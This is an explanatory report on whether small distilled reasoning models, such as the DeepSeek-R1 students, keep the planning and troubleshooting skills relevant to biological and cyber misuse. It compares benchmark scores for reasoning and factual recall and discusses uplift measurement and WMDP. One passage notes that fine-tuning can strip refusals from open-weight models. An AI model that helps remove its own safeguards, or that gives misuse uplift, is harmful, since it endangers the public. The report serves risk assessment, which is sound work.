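# Do small distilled reasoning models keep the planning and troubleshooting skills that matter for biological and cyber misuse?

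## What are distilled reasoning models, and why might they matter for misuse?

A distilled reasoning model is a small language model trained on the step-by-step solutions of a larger one. The best-known examples are six models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek took existing models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and trained them further on text from its own large model, DeepSeek-R1. These six, the R1 students, are good at mathematics and code for their size but poor at recalling facts, and the smaller ones run on a phone or a laptop. This matters for misuse because someone who wanted help with a biological weapon or a computer intrusion would need facts, but would also need a plan and some idea of what went wrong if it failed. If small models lack the facts but keep the planning skills, they may still provide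 the more dangerous part of that help.

### How a small model picks up reasoning from a large one

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those predictions, and pretraining is the long first stage in which a developer adjusts them to fit a huge body of text. Everything the model can recall unaided is stored in its parameters, so a model with fewer of them has less room for facts. The number of parameters also determines which devices can run the model. At four bits per parameter, a common compression, a 4-billion-parameter model takes up about 2 gigabytes and fits on a recent phone, while a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes and needs a good laptop. Here, "small" means up to about 35 billion parameters, and "phone-sized" means up to about 4 billion.

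Models often answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one whose training makes it routinely produce a long chain. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one way to train such a model. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. It rewarded correct final answers in the right format, regardless of how the model reached them. During this reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example), the responses grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although the model received no new reference material. DeepSeek found the resulting model, R1-Zero, weak at writing and open-domain question answering, attributed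 this to the narrow training, and added other kinds of data to produce R1.

Distillation passes the habit on, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses DeepSeek as its example. The large model is the teacher and the small one the student. The developer collects problems, has the teacher write a full solution to each, and usually throws away the solutions with wrong answers. It then fine-tunes the student on the rest, which means continuing the training of an already finished model on a smaller, chosen set of text. If $x$ is a problem and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the teacher's solution, this training lowers

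$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token the teacher actually wrote next. The loss is low when the student finds every step of the teacher's solution likely. The method is cheap: according to the *International AI Safety Report*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. It also has a ceiling, since it needs a teacher that already exists. Distillation spreads capability quickly and does not, by itself, push the frontier forward.

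A student starts with the knowledge from its own pretraining, and distillation adds only the facts that appear in the teacher's solutions. Methods such as trying a case, checking it and backing up recur in nearly every solution, while a given fact about a protein appears once or never. An R1 student never had most of the knowledge R1 can recall, so "lost" and "kept" are imprecise words. Comparing the student with its teacher shows how much of the teacher's skill transferred. Comparing it with the same Qwen or Llama model before distillation shows what the extra training added or took away. DeepSeek's statement that its students surpass the original instruction-tuned versions rests on the second comparison, and doesn't show how far they trail R1.

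Developers also make small reasoning models in other ways. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts open models by how they were made, listing distillation alongside reinforcement learning, added controls on thinking time, and merging several models' parameters. Two models can differ in several of these ways, so a gap between their scores rarely shows the effect of distillation alone.

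### What it means to release the weights

A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters, which are also called weights. OpenAI tells users that they can download its open gpt-oss models, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them. The parameters of a hosted model such as ChatGPT stay on the company's servers, and every request passes through those servers, so the company can log requests, filter answers, close an account or withdraw the model. A copy on a laptop needs no connection, and the developer sees none of the requests sent to it.

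Developers also cannot take back an open model after releasing it. In the model card for gpt-oss, the safety document that accompanied the release, OpenAI noted that attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Refusals are therefore poor evidence of what a determined owner could get out of an open model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards resist this kind of tampering and concluded that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in July 2026 that open release of models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That warning is about models with dangerous capabilities, and people disagree about whether a phone-sized student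 has any.

### Uplift, and who might get it

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the best alternative, usually the internet. Written as a difference,

$$U = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success with the best alternative})$$

A model can score very well and still give no uplift if a search engine would have served as well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with people in which the control group could search the web but had to avoid all language models, including the AI summaries in search results. That baseline suits a question about language models in general. A fairer comparison for a new small open model would also include the open models that anyone can already download, and the uplift over those will be smaller.

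How much a model could help with misuse depends on the user's experience. Zhang and colleagues defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Novices lack facts, vocabulary, judgement and hands-on skill. A trained person, such as a biology graduate or a working programmer, has the general skills but lacks the specifics of an unfamiliar task. An expert team has most of both, so any gain would come from better ideas or saved time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) ranks trials with experts as the most risk-relevant evidence in biology, but only Anthropic runs them, and outsiders cannot replicate the results.

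*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) separates generative uplift, which is help in creating a plan from nothing, from revisionist uplift, which is help in improving an existing plan. The results for the two differed in its tests. The framework also scores scientific accuracy separately from operational skill. In the chemical domain, the tested model gave no detectable scientific uplift, but its help in refining the operational side of existing plans came close to the level of concern. A small model that reasons well but recalls poorly might plausibly also be of little use for starting a plan and more use for criticising one, though the framework's tests used a frontier model.

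Success in the real world also depends on a chain of stages. If $p_i$ is the chance of completing stage $i$ once the earlier ones are done, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n \le \min_i p_i$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of getting the planning right from 50% to 95%, and that a hands-on stage succeeds 2% of the time. The chance of overall success nearly doubles but stays below 2%. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, frontier models in biology already give large uplift at the informational stage, close to the ceiling of the available tests, while uplift across the full chain is currently low and uncertain because physical work and tacit knowledge limit it.

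### Three meanings of "procedural"

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and seldom write down. Describing a model's help as "procedural" causes a lot of confusion because it mixes tacit knowledge with other things.

- *General stepwise reasoning* is the ability to break a problem into parts, put them in order and carry a conclusion from one to the next. Algebra needs it, and so does planning a house move.
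- *Written know-how* is knowledge of how people do a particular thing: the order of operations in a published laboratory method, or the options of a particular software tool. Its content is a list of steps, but a model that produces it closed-book is recalling a fact.
- *Troubleshooting* is working out why an attempt failed and what to try next.

Here, procedural reasoning means ordering steps, choosing the next one and diagnosing a failure from the information at hand. It includes general stepwise reasoning but not written know-how. Troubleshooting can require both, as well as experience. If a student's routine test for DNA comes up blank, listing the likely causes takes knowledge of the method, while choosing the one check that would rule out half of them takes reasoning. Suspecting that the samples sat too long on the bench may take having made the same mistake before.

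What counts as tacit knowledge can change. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) notes that experts find much of what they know hard to put into words, and reports that language models can extract some of it from records of the experts' decisions. Evaluators also use the term loosely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a benchmark, a standard set of graded test items, as its main indicator of tacit knowledge in biology, although a benchmark can only test knowledge that someone has already written down.

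### The hypothesis in two parts

The worry about small distilled models combines two claims:

(a) Distillation keeps procedural reasoning better than factual recall.

(b) Procedural reasoning is the part of a model's ability that gives uplift.

The case for (a) is the argument from the training loss above and the lopsided scores of the R1 students. The case for (b) starts from the baseline in the definition of uplift. Published facts are on the internet, so a model that recites them adds little. But a model that reasons well may be able to take a description of what went wrong and suggest what to change next, which a search engine cannot do.

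Part (a) can be true while (b) is false, for at least three reasons. The model may lack a necessary fact or have it wrong, in which case good reasoning won't help the user. The user may lack bench skills, which no text supplies. Or the reasoning that a student learned on mathematics may not carry over to a failed experiment, where the evidence is messy and no program can check the answer. Part (a) is also only comparative. A student could keep a third of its teacher's reasoning and a tenth of its factual recall, which would satisfy (a), and still be too weak to help anyone.

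A closed-book test makes the model answer from its parameters alone, while an open-book test supplies documents, search or tool output. A failure is information-limited when the model lacks the needed information. It is compute-limited when the information is in the model but the model does not extract it, in which case longer thinking might help. Missing information is not always obvious from outside, because the model may give a fluent wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, where "I don't know" does not count as a wrong answer.

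### What the WMDP benchmark measures

Most published scores for hazardous knowledge come from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed anything sensitive. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because the released questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The biology questions mostly test knowledge of facts. The cyber questions are more mixed, and some require reasoning about source code and binary files.

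Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine that knowledge into a sequence of steps. For a distilled student, the inference from a low score is the less reliable of the two, because it holds only if the model has no source of facts beyond its own parameters. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of their models' training text, and the models could still answer questions about it when given the relevant passage. The scoring method also penalises reasoning models, because Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable as its immediate answer, which leaves no room for a chain of thought.

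Guessing from the answer options, by contrast, can raise scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. When they showed three models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on 405 questions, about 32% of the set. The team's own unfiltered model of 6.9 billion parameters scored 53% on the full set but 43% on the 868 questions left after removing those 405.

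*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes two ways a model can answer from the options alone. It can pick the odd one out, or it can infer the question from the options and answer that. The second takes real reasoning, so reasoning distillation might well improve it. A distilled model could then gain several points on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, without having learned anything hazardous. A small rise in WMDP score after distillation is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluators have removed the guessable questions.

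## How much reasoning do the DeepSeek-R1 students keep?

DeepSeek published mathematics, science and coding scores for all six R1 students. These scores can be used to check part (a) of the hypothesis, that distillation keeps procedural reasoning better than factual recall. On a hard mathematics contest, the 14-billion-parameter student gets 87% of R1's score, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student gets 36%. The meaning of these percentages depends on the text DeepSeek trained the students on, the model each student started from, and the choice of test.

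### How DeepSeek made the students

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote solutions that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base, fine-tuned it on a few thousand solutions in a more conversational style, and ran a round of reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write solutions in bulk, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on those solutions and ran another round of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

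DeepSeek also used the bulk text, about 800,000 samples, to train the students. One appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the samples as R1's own output. The more precise appendix on data traces the reasoning samples to the checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the model) from the first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had this checkpoint write several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. Fixed rules checked most answers, and DeepSeek-V3 compared some of the others with a reference answer. DeepSeek also dropped solutions that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It reported that creating the data took 5,000 GPU-hours and cost about $10,000.

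Of the 804,745 samples, 395,285 are mathematics problems, 211,129 are coding problems, and 177,812 are general requests, such as creative writing, role-play and open questions. The rest are 10,395 logic questions and 10,124 science and engineering questions, which came from public textbooks and online repositories. The mathematics and code solutions are also the longest, so together they make up about 92% of the tokens, while the science and engineering questions make up about 1%. The breakdown does not list biology separately.

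The coding samples include debugging tasks, so the students saw worked examples of diagnosing failures, but only in programs. Nearly every sample is a single question and answer, and DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. The same limit presumably applies to the students. This matters for troubleshooting because someone with a failed experiment usually tries a suggestion, reports the result and asks again.

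DeepSeek trained each starting model on the samples for two or three passes. It did not then train the students with reinforcement learning, because it wanted to show the effect of distillation alone, although it wrote that reinforcement learning "could substantially boost model performance". The students' scores are therefore a poor guide to the best performance models of their size can reach.

### The students' scores

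DeepSeek tested the students on five benchmarks:

- AIME 2024 is a set of 30 contest problems whose answers are whole numbers.
- MATH is a set of 500 easier competition problems.
- GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.
- LiveCodeBench collects recent programming-contest problems.
- The Codeforces rating estimates how a model would rank among human contestants on a programming site.

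The percentages below are average scores for a single attempt.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671B) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| R1-Dev3 (671B) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 1746 |
| Llama student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
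| Qwen student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Llama student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
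| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |

R1-Dev3 is DeepSeek-V3-Base after fine-tuning on the bulk text and before the last round of reinforcement learning. It is in effect a seventh student, with 671 billion parameters, and it nearly matches R1 on everything except the Codeforces rating. The 1.5B student, fine-tuned on the same text, scored barely a third as high as R1-Dev3 on AIME. How much a model gains from the text therefore depends heavily on its size and on what it learned in pretraining.

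The smallest student's abilities are uneven compared with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two large commercial models from 2024 that do not write long chains of thought. It solves three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but on GPQA it scores only 9 points above the 25% expected from random guessing, while GPT-4o scores 25 points above that level and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.

Part of this imbalance was there before distillation. The 1.5B and 7B students started from Qwen2.5-Math, a family that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, while the others started from general models. This is a confound, meaning a second difference that could explain the same result. A specialised start would raise a student's mathematics score and might lower its science score, whatever R1's solutions contributed. (Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek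 Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared the models' handling of risky questions before and after distillation, and list instruction-tuned starting models for all six students. DeepSeek's own list, used in the table, does so only for the 70B one.)

The confound from specialisation is probably modest for AIME. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an earlier specialised model, scored only 7.9% on AIME 2024, so specialisation without long reasoning does not produce a high score. The 8B Llama student, which started from a general model, trails the 7B Qwen student by 5 points on AIME, ties with it on GPQA and is 2 points ahead on LiveCodeBench. The two students also differ in model family, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the effect. At 1.5B there is no general model to compare with, and the confound could be larger.

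### What share of R1's score do they keep?

Guessing earns almost nothing on AIME, so the share a student keeps there is its score divided by R1's. For the 1.5B student this is 28.9 / 79.8, or 36%. GPQA needs a correction, because each question has four options. Suppose a model can answer a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its score is then

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

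and the share kept is the student's $k$ divided by R1's:

$$\frac{k_{\text{student}}}{k_{\text{R1}}} = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - 0.25}{s_{\text{R1}} - 0.25}$$

For the 1.5B student, this gives (33.8 − 25) / (71.5 − 25), or 19%. The same calculation gives the following shares for all six students.

| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 36% | 86% | 26% | 19% |
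| Qwen 7B | 70% | 95% | 57% | 52% |
| Llama 8B | 63% | 92% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen 14B | 87% | 97% | 81% | 73% |
| Qwen 32B | 91% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama 70B | 88% | 97% | 87% | 86% |

Every student keeps more of R1's performance on AIME than on GPQA. The difference is about 17 percentage points for the 1.5B and 7B students and about 1 point for the 70B student. This matches the prediction in part (a), since GPQA needs more stored knowledge than contest mathematics.

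It is weak evidence, though, because a test's difficulty matters as much as its subject. The 1.5B student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH and 36% on AIME. Both test mathematics, but this 50-point gap is far wider than the gap between AIME and GPQA. R1 scores near the maximum on MATH, so a weaker model can come close to it. The 1.5B student also keeps only 26% of R1's score on LiveCodeBench, although contest programming requires few obscure facts. A low share on GPQA could therefore reflect missing knowledge or just hard questions.

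GPQA questions also test knowledge and reasoning together, so the score doesn't show which one a student lacks. A student that gets a chemistry question wrong may not know how a compound behaves, or it may know and draw the wrong conclusion. The correction for guessing is also sensitive to the assumed chance level. If a model can rule out some bad options without knowing the answer, its chance of guessing correctly is higher than 25%. At a chance level of 30%, the 1.5B student's share would fall from 19% to 9%, while the 14B student's would only fall from 73% to 70%.

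DeepSeek also gave Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point of the 32B student, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems instead of training it on R1's solutions. This version scored 47.0% on AIME, 40.2% on LiveCodeBench and 55.0% on GPQA. The distilled student scored 26 points higher on AIME, 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 7 points higher on GPQA. Both versions had the same knowledge from pretraining, so the advantage of training on R1's solutions was much larger in mathematics and code than in science. I read this as better support for (a) than the shares in the table, but the distillation text was 92% mathematics and code by length, so a student would improve most on those tests anyway.

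None of the five benchmarks tests factual recall. DeepSeek tested R1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but published no SimpleQA scores for the students. Its table covers only the reasoning half of (a), so evidence on recall has to come from other teams. The five benchmarks don't test planning or troubleshooting either, because their problems are fully specified and have checkable answers.

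The single-attempt scores also understate what the small students can do at mathematics. DeepSeek had each model answer every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised the 1.5B student from 28.9% to 52.7%, the 7B student from 55.5% to 83.3%, and R1 from 79.8% to 86.7%, leaving the 7B student one problem behind R1. Single-attempt failures were thus often compute-limited, because the student could reach the answer but not reliably. Voting works on AIME because correct solutions to a problem all end in the same number. Good plans for an experiment would differ from one another, so a user would need some other way to pick the best of 64.

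### Why phone-sized models gain less from long solutions

The only phone-sized R1 student, the 1.5B model, is the weakest of the six. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models of that size benefit from long solutions at all. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters separately on two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. A reasoning model had written one set, with long solutions full of checks and second thoughts, and an ordinary model had written short solutions for the other. They then averaged each student's scores on five mathematics tests.

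Larger students scored higher when trained on long solutions, and smaller ones when trained on short solutions. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 73.0 with long solutions and 59.3 with short ones. For the 7B model the difference was less than 2 points. The 3B model averaged 40.3 with long solutions and 43.4 with short ones, and the 1.5B model averaged 27.0 and 34.2. For the Llama models, the switch also came somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3B Qwen model averaged only 33.5 with the 32B R1 student as its teacher.

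Li, Yue and colleagues suggest that small models know too little about a subject to follow long arguments in it, because fine-tuning on long solutions hurt a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics much less than the general 1.5B model. They also found that fine-tuning most changed the likelihood of stylistic tokens such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A small student might therefore learn to sound as if it is checking its work without getting better at finding mistakes.

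If the explanation is right, it weakens the idea that distillation can separate reasoning from knowledge, because a model that knows little biology would also learn less from worked examples of reasoning about biology. So far the evidence comes from one pair of models and one subject.

The finding is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The students always picked the most probable next token, which DeepSeek reports makes long-solution models repeat themselves more often. That would penalise the students trained on long solutions. The training set was also about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek's. The 3B model got its best average, 45.9, from a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short ones, so a small share of long solutions did help.

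Reinforcement learning after distillation helps too. *R^3* (2026) describes a method that raised the 1.5B R1 student's AIME 2024 score from 28.1% to 47.5%, about 60% of R1's score, and shortened its average solution from 12,270 tokens to 7,574. The 36% share therefore came from how DeepSeek trained the student, not from a limit on 1.5B models. DeepSeek's early attempts to train 7B and 16B models by reinforcement learning alone failed to improve their AIME scores, so small models may need worked solutions before they can gain much from rewards.

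Training a small general-purpose model on a large model's long solutions is therefore a poor way to get a strong reasoning model onto a phone. In early 2025, this was a reason to doubt that phones would run such models, but developers have since found better methods.

### Small reasoning models in 2026

By November 2025, ten months after the release of the R1 students, a team at the Chinese company Sina Weibo had trained a 1.5B model, VibeThinker, that matched R1 on contest mathematics. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* that it scored 80.3% on AIME 2024, against R1's 79.8%, and 74.4% on AIME 2025, against 70.0%. Its base model scored 6.7% and 4.3%. The team distilled a deliberately varied set of solutions into the model, then used reinforcement learning to favour the correct ones. The training cost $7,800 in total. They acknowledge a considerable gap between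 small and large models on tests of general knowledge.

*EdgeRock* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of recent compact models alongside its own, EdgeRock-4B. The AIME column below is the average of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 contests. The LiveCodeBench column can't be compared with the students' scores above because DeepSeek used a different release of the test.

| Model | Developer | AIME 2024–2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
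|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB | 87.8 | 67.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 86.1 | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| EdgeRock-4B | Rock Matrix | 82.9 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| Granite4.2-3B | IBM | 82.2 | | |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | NVIDIA | 57.1 | 43.4 | 66.4 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | Liquid AI | 56.2 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google | 40.1 | 55.6 | 69.1 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Microsoft | 38.9 | 48.0 | 35.3 |

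Qwen3.5-4B scored 89.6% on AIME 2024 alone, 10 points above R1, and it also beat R1 on GPQA. It scored 87.9% on the 2026 contest, so familiarity with old problems probably explains little of its lead. The two best models on AIME are rivals of Ji and colleagues' own model, which makes bias in its favor less of a concern. The comparison with R1 is less exact because the tests took place in different years under different settings. For example, Ji and colleagues let EdgeRock-4B write up to 131,072 tokens per answer, four times DeepSeek's limit.

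Larger models still score higher within a family. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) cites Google's own figures of 89.2% on AIME 2026 and 84.3% on GPQA for the 31B version of Gemma 4, released in April 2026. Gemma 4 E4B scores far lower on both tests, though part of the gap may come from settings, since users can turn step-by-step thinking on or off. The models in the table range from 39% to 88% on AIME at roughly similar sizes, so the developer's training method also matters a lot.

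Not all of these models fit comfortably on a phone. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile game, limits Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.6 GB file, to phones with at least 8 GB of memory. The developers listed E4B as needing at least 12 GB and rejected it as too large without downloading it. MiniCPM5-2B is closer to the practical size. Longer reasoning also uses more memory, because most models store data about every token they have written. For Qwen3.5-4B, this data takes up about 3 GB after 100,000 tokens at the precision Ji and colleagues used. A solution of 10,000 tokens, near the average for the 1.5B R1 student, would need about a tenth of that.

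Ji and colleagues tried to remove this growth in memory use with EdgeRock-4B, which they made from Qwen3.5-4B by replacing the growing store with one of fixed size and training the model further. EdgeRock-4B kept 96% of Qwen3.5-4B's AIME score, but only 81% of its LiveCodeBench score and, after the correction for guessing, 76% of its GPQA score. A mathematics score is therefore a poor summary of what a model keeps.

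MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B differ in a similar way. Better training has brought phone-sized models level with R1 on contest mathematics, where the 2B model is slightly better than the 4B. The 2B model is also 8 points better at code, but it is 10 points worse on GPQA and 12 points worse on both MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two broad tests that rely more on knowledge.

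## How much do small reasoning models know, and can longer thinking make up the gap?

Tests such as GPQA measure a mix of knowledge and reasoning. Closed-book questions that each ask for one fact, with no answer options, measure factual recall more directly. On the hardest test of this kind, most small reasoning models get fewer than one question in ten right. Longer thinking can help only if the missing facts are stored in the models' parameters but hard to retrieve.

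### Closed-book recall in gpt-oss-20b

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 factual questions with short answers, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Its writers looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, and a score of 10% doesn't mean that a model knows 10% of all facts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a similar set of questions about people, for the company's two open models and its hosted o4-mini. The smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion parameters and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. The "wrong" columns below are hallucination rates, and the model declined to answer the remaining questions.

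| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | PersonQA right | PersonQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.1 | 71.5 | 6.7 | 91.4 | 15.5 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8 | 80.1 | 16.8 | 78.2 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
| o4-mini | | | 23.4 | 75.0 | 35.6 | 36.1 |

The 20b model gets 96% of the 120b model's AIME score, 84% of its GPQA score after the correction for guessing, and 40% of its SimpleQA score. OpenAI expected a gap in recall, saying that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. It taught both models to reason by reinforcement learning, much as it had trained its earlier model o3, so gpt-oss-20b is not a distilled student like the R1 students. Strong mathematics with weak recall is therefore a general feature of small reasoning models, whether or not they are distilled.

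The 20b model declined to answer only 1.9% of the SimpleQA questions and got nearly all the others wrong. A wrong answer is worse for a user than no answer, because someone who doesn't know enough to check it can't tell it from a right one.

### The R1 students and the models they started from

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested four of the R1 students and their starting models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a set of 17,944 easier trivia questions. They removed the Wikipedia excerpts that normally come with TriviaQA, so the models had to answer from memory. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers. R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA and 79.0% on TriviaQA.

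| Student | SimpleQA, starting model | SimpleQA, student | Share of R1's score | TriviaQA, starting model | TriviaQA, student | Share of R1's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 14% | 63.2 | 47.2 | 60% |
| Qwen 14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 18% | 64.3 | 58.6 | 74% |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 26% | 64.1 | 63.0 | 80% |
| Llama 70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 59% | 74.1 | 75.2 | 95% |

These figures cover the recall half of part (a). The 32B student keeps 91% of R1's AIME score, 80% of its TriviaQA score and 26% of its SimpleQA score, so the gap between mathematics and recall depends on how hard the tests are, as it did when comparing MATH with AIME. AIME 2024 and TriviaQA are the fairest pair because R1 scores about the same on both (79.8% and 79.0%). On this pair, the share of R1's score that the student keeps is higher for mathematics than for trivia by 11 percentage points at 32B, 13 at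 14B and 3 at 8B, while at 70B it is slightly higher for trivia. Part (a) therefore holds clearly for obscure facts but only modestly for common ones.

Most of the gap in knowledge of obscure facts also existed before distillation. The 32B student trails R1 by 21.1 points on SimpleQA, and its starting model already trailed by 18.8.

Distillation had a smaller and less regular effect. The 14B student's SimpleQA score barely moved, while the 8B student lost a quarter of its TriviaQA score. Some reasoning models recall more than their non-reasoning counterparts. On SimpleQA, R1 scored 4.7 points above DeepSeek-V3, and the 9-billion-parameter GLM-Z1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 4.5% against its counterpart's 3.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on long solutions followed by reinforcement learning tends to improve recall slightly, and that either step alone tends to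 damage it. For example, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which Xiaomi trained by reinforcement learning alone, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. They compared models that companies had already released, so the training data and settings differ along with the method, and they say that a proper test would need controlled training runs.

Some of the lost points may come from models getting stuck in loops rather than losing facts. Yao and colleagues found that some of the students' wrong answers show "flaw repetition", in which the model repeats the same mistaken reasoning in slightly different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. On TriviaQA, this appeared in 17.9% of one Qwen student's wrong answers, against 5.8% for the 32B version of GLM-Z1. The size of the parameter change doesn't explain the losses, since GLM-Z1-32B moved more than three times as far from its starting point as the 14B student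 did, and GLM-Z1-32B's recall improved.

(Yao and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether its answer would be right, and reported that distillation destroys this signal. The accuracies they give for the probe on the 8B student and its starting model, 47.2% and 63.2%, are identical to the two models' TriviaQA scores. Other rows match in the same way. This looks like a copying error, so the probe result is best ignored.)

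Other small reasoning models from 2025 do no better on SimpleQA. Yao and colleagues measured 5.2% for Qwen3-14B, 6.7% for Qwen3-32B and 9.0% for GLM-Z1-32B. Models of 8 to 32 billion parameters score about 4% to 9% regardless of developer or training method, though their mathematics scores vary widely.

### Hallucination in the R1 students

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared the students with ordinary models on three tests of truthfulness. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, HalluQA does something similar in Chinese, and HaluEval-QA asks the model to pick the correct one of two answers. The 7B student answered 6.9% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, against 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 8B Llama student scored 8.8%, against 26.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Larger students did better (19.7% at 32B) but still trailed R1, which scored 45.2%.

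Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the students' low scores. Picking one of the two options at random on HaluEval-QA would score 50%, but the 7B and 8B students scored 11.6% and 14.6%. Part of the shortfall may come from students failing to give a usable answer, and the same could be true of the other two tests. The comparison models are also not the students' exact starting points, since the 7B student began as a mathematics specialist. The figures show that the students are unreliable in ordinary use, but they don't give a good estimate of how many facts the students hold.

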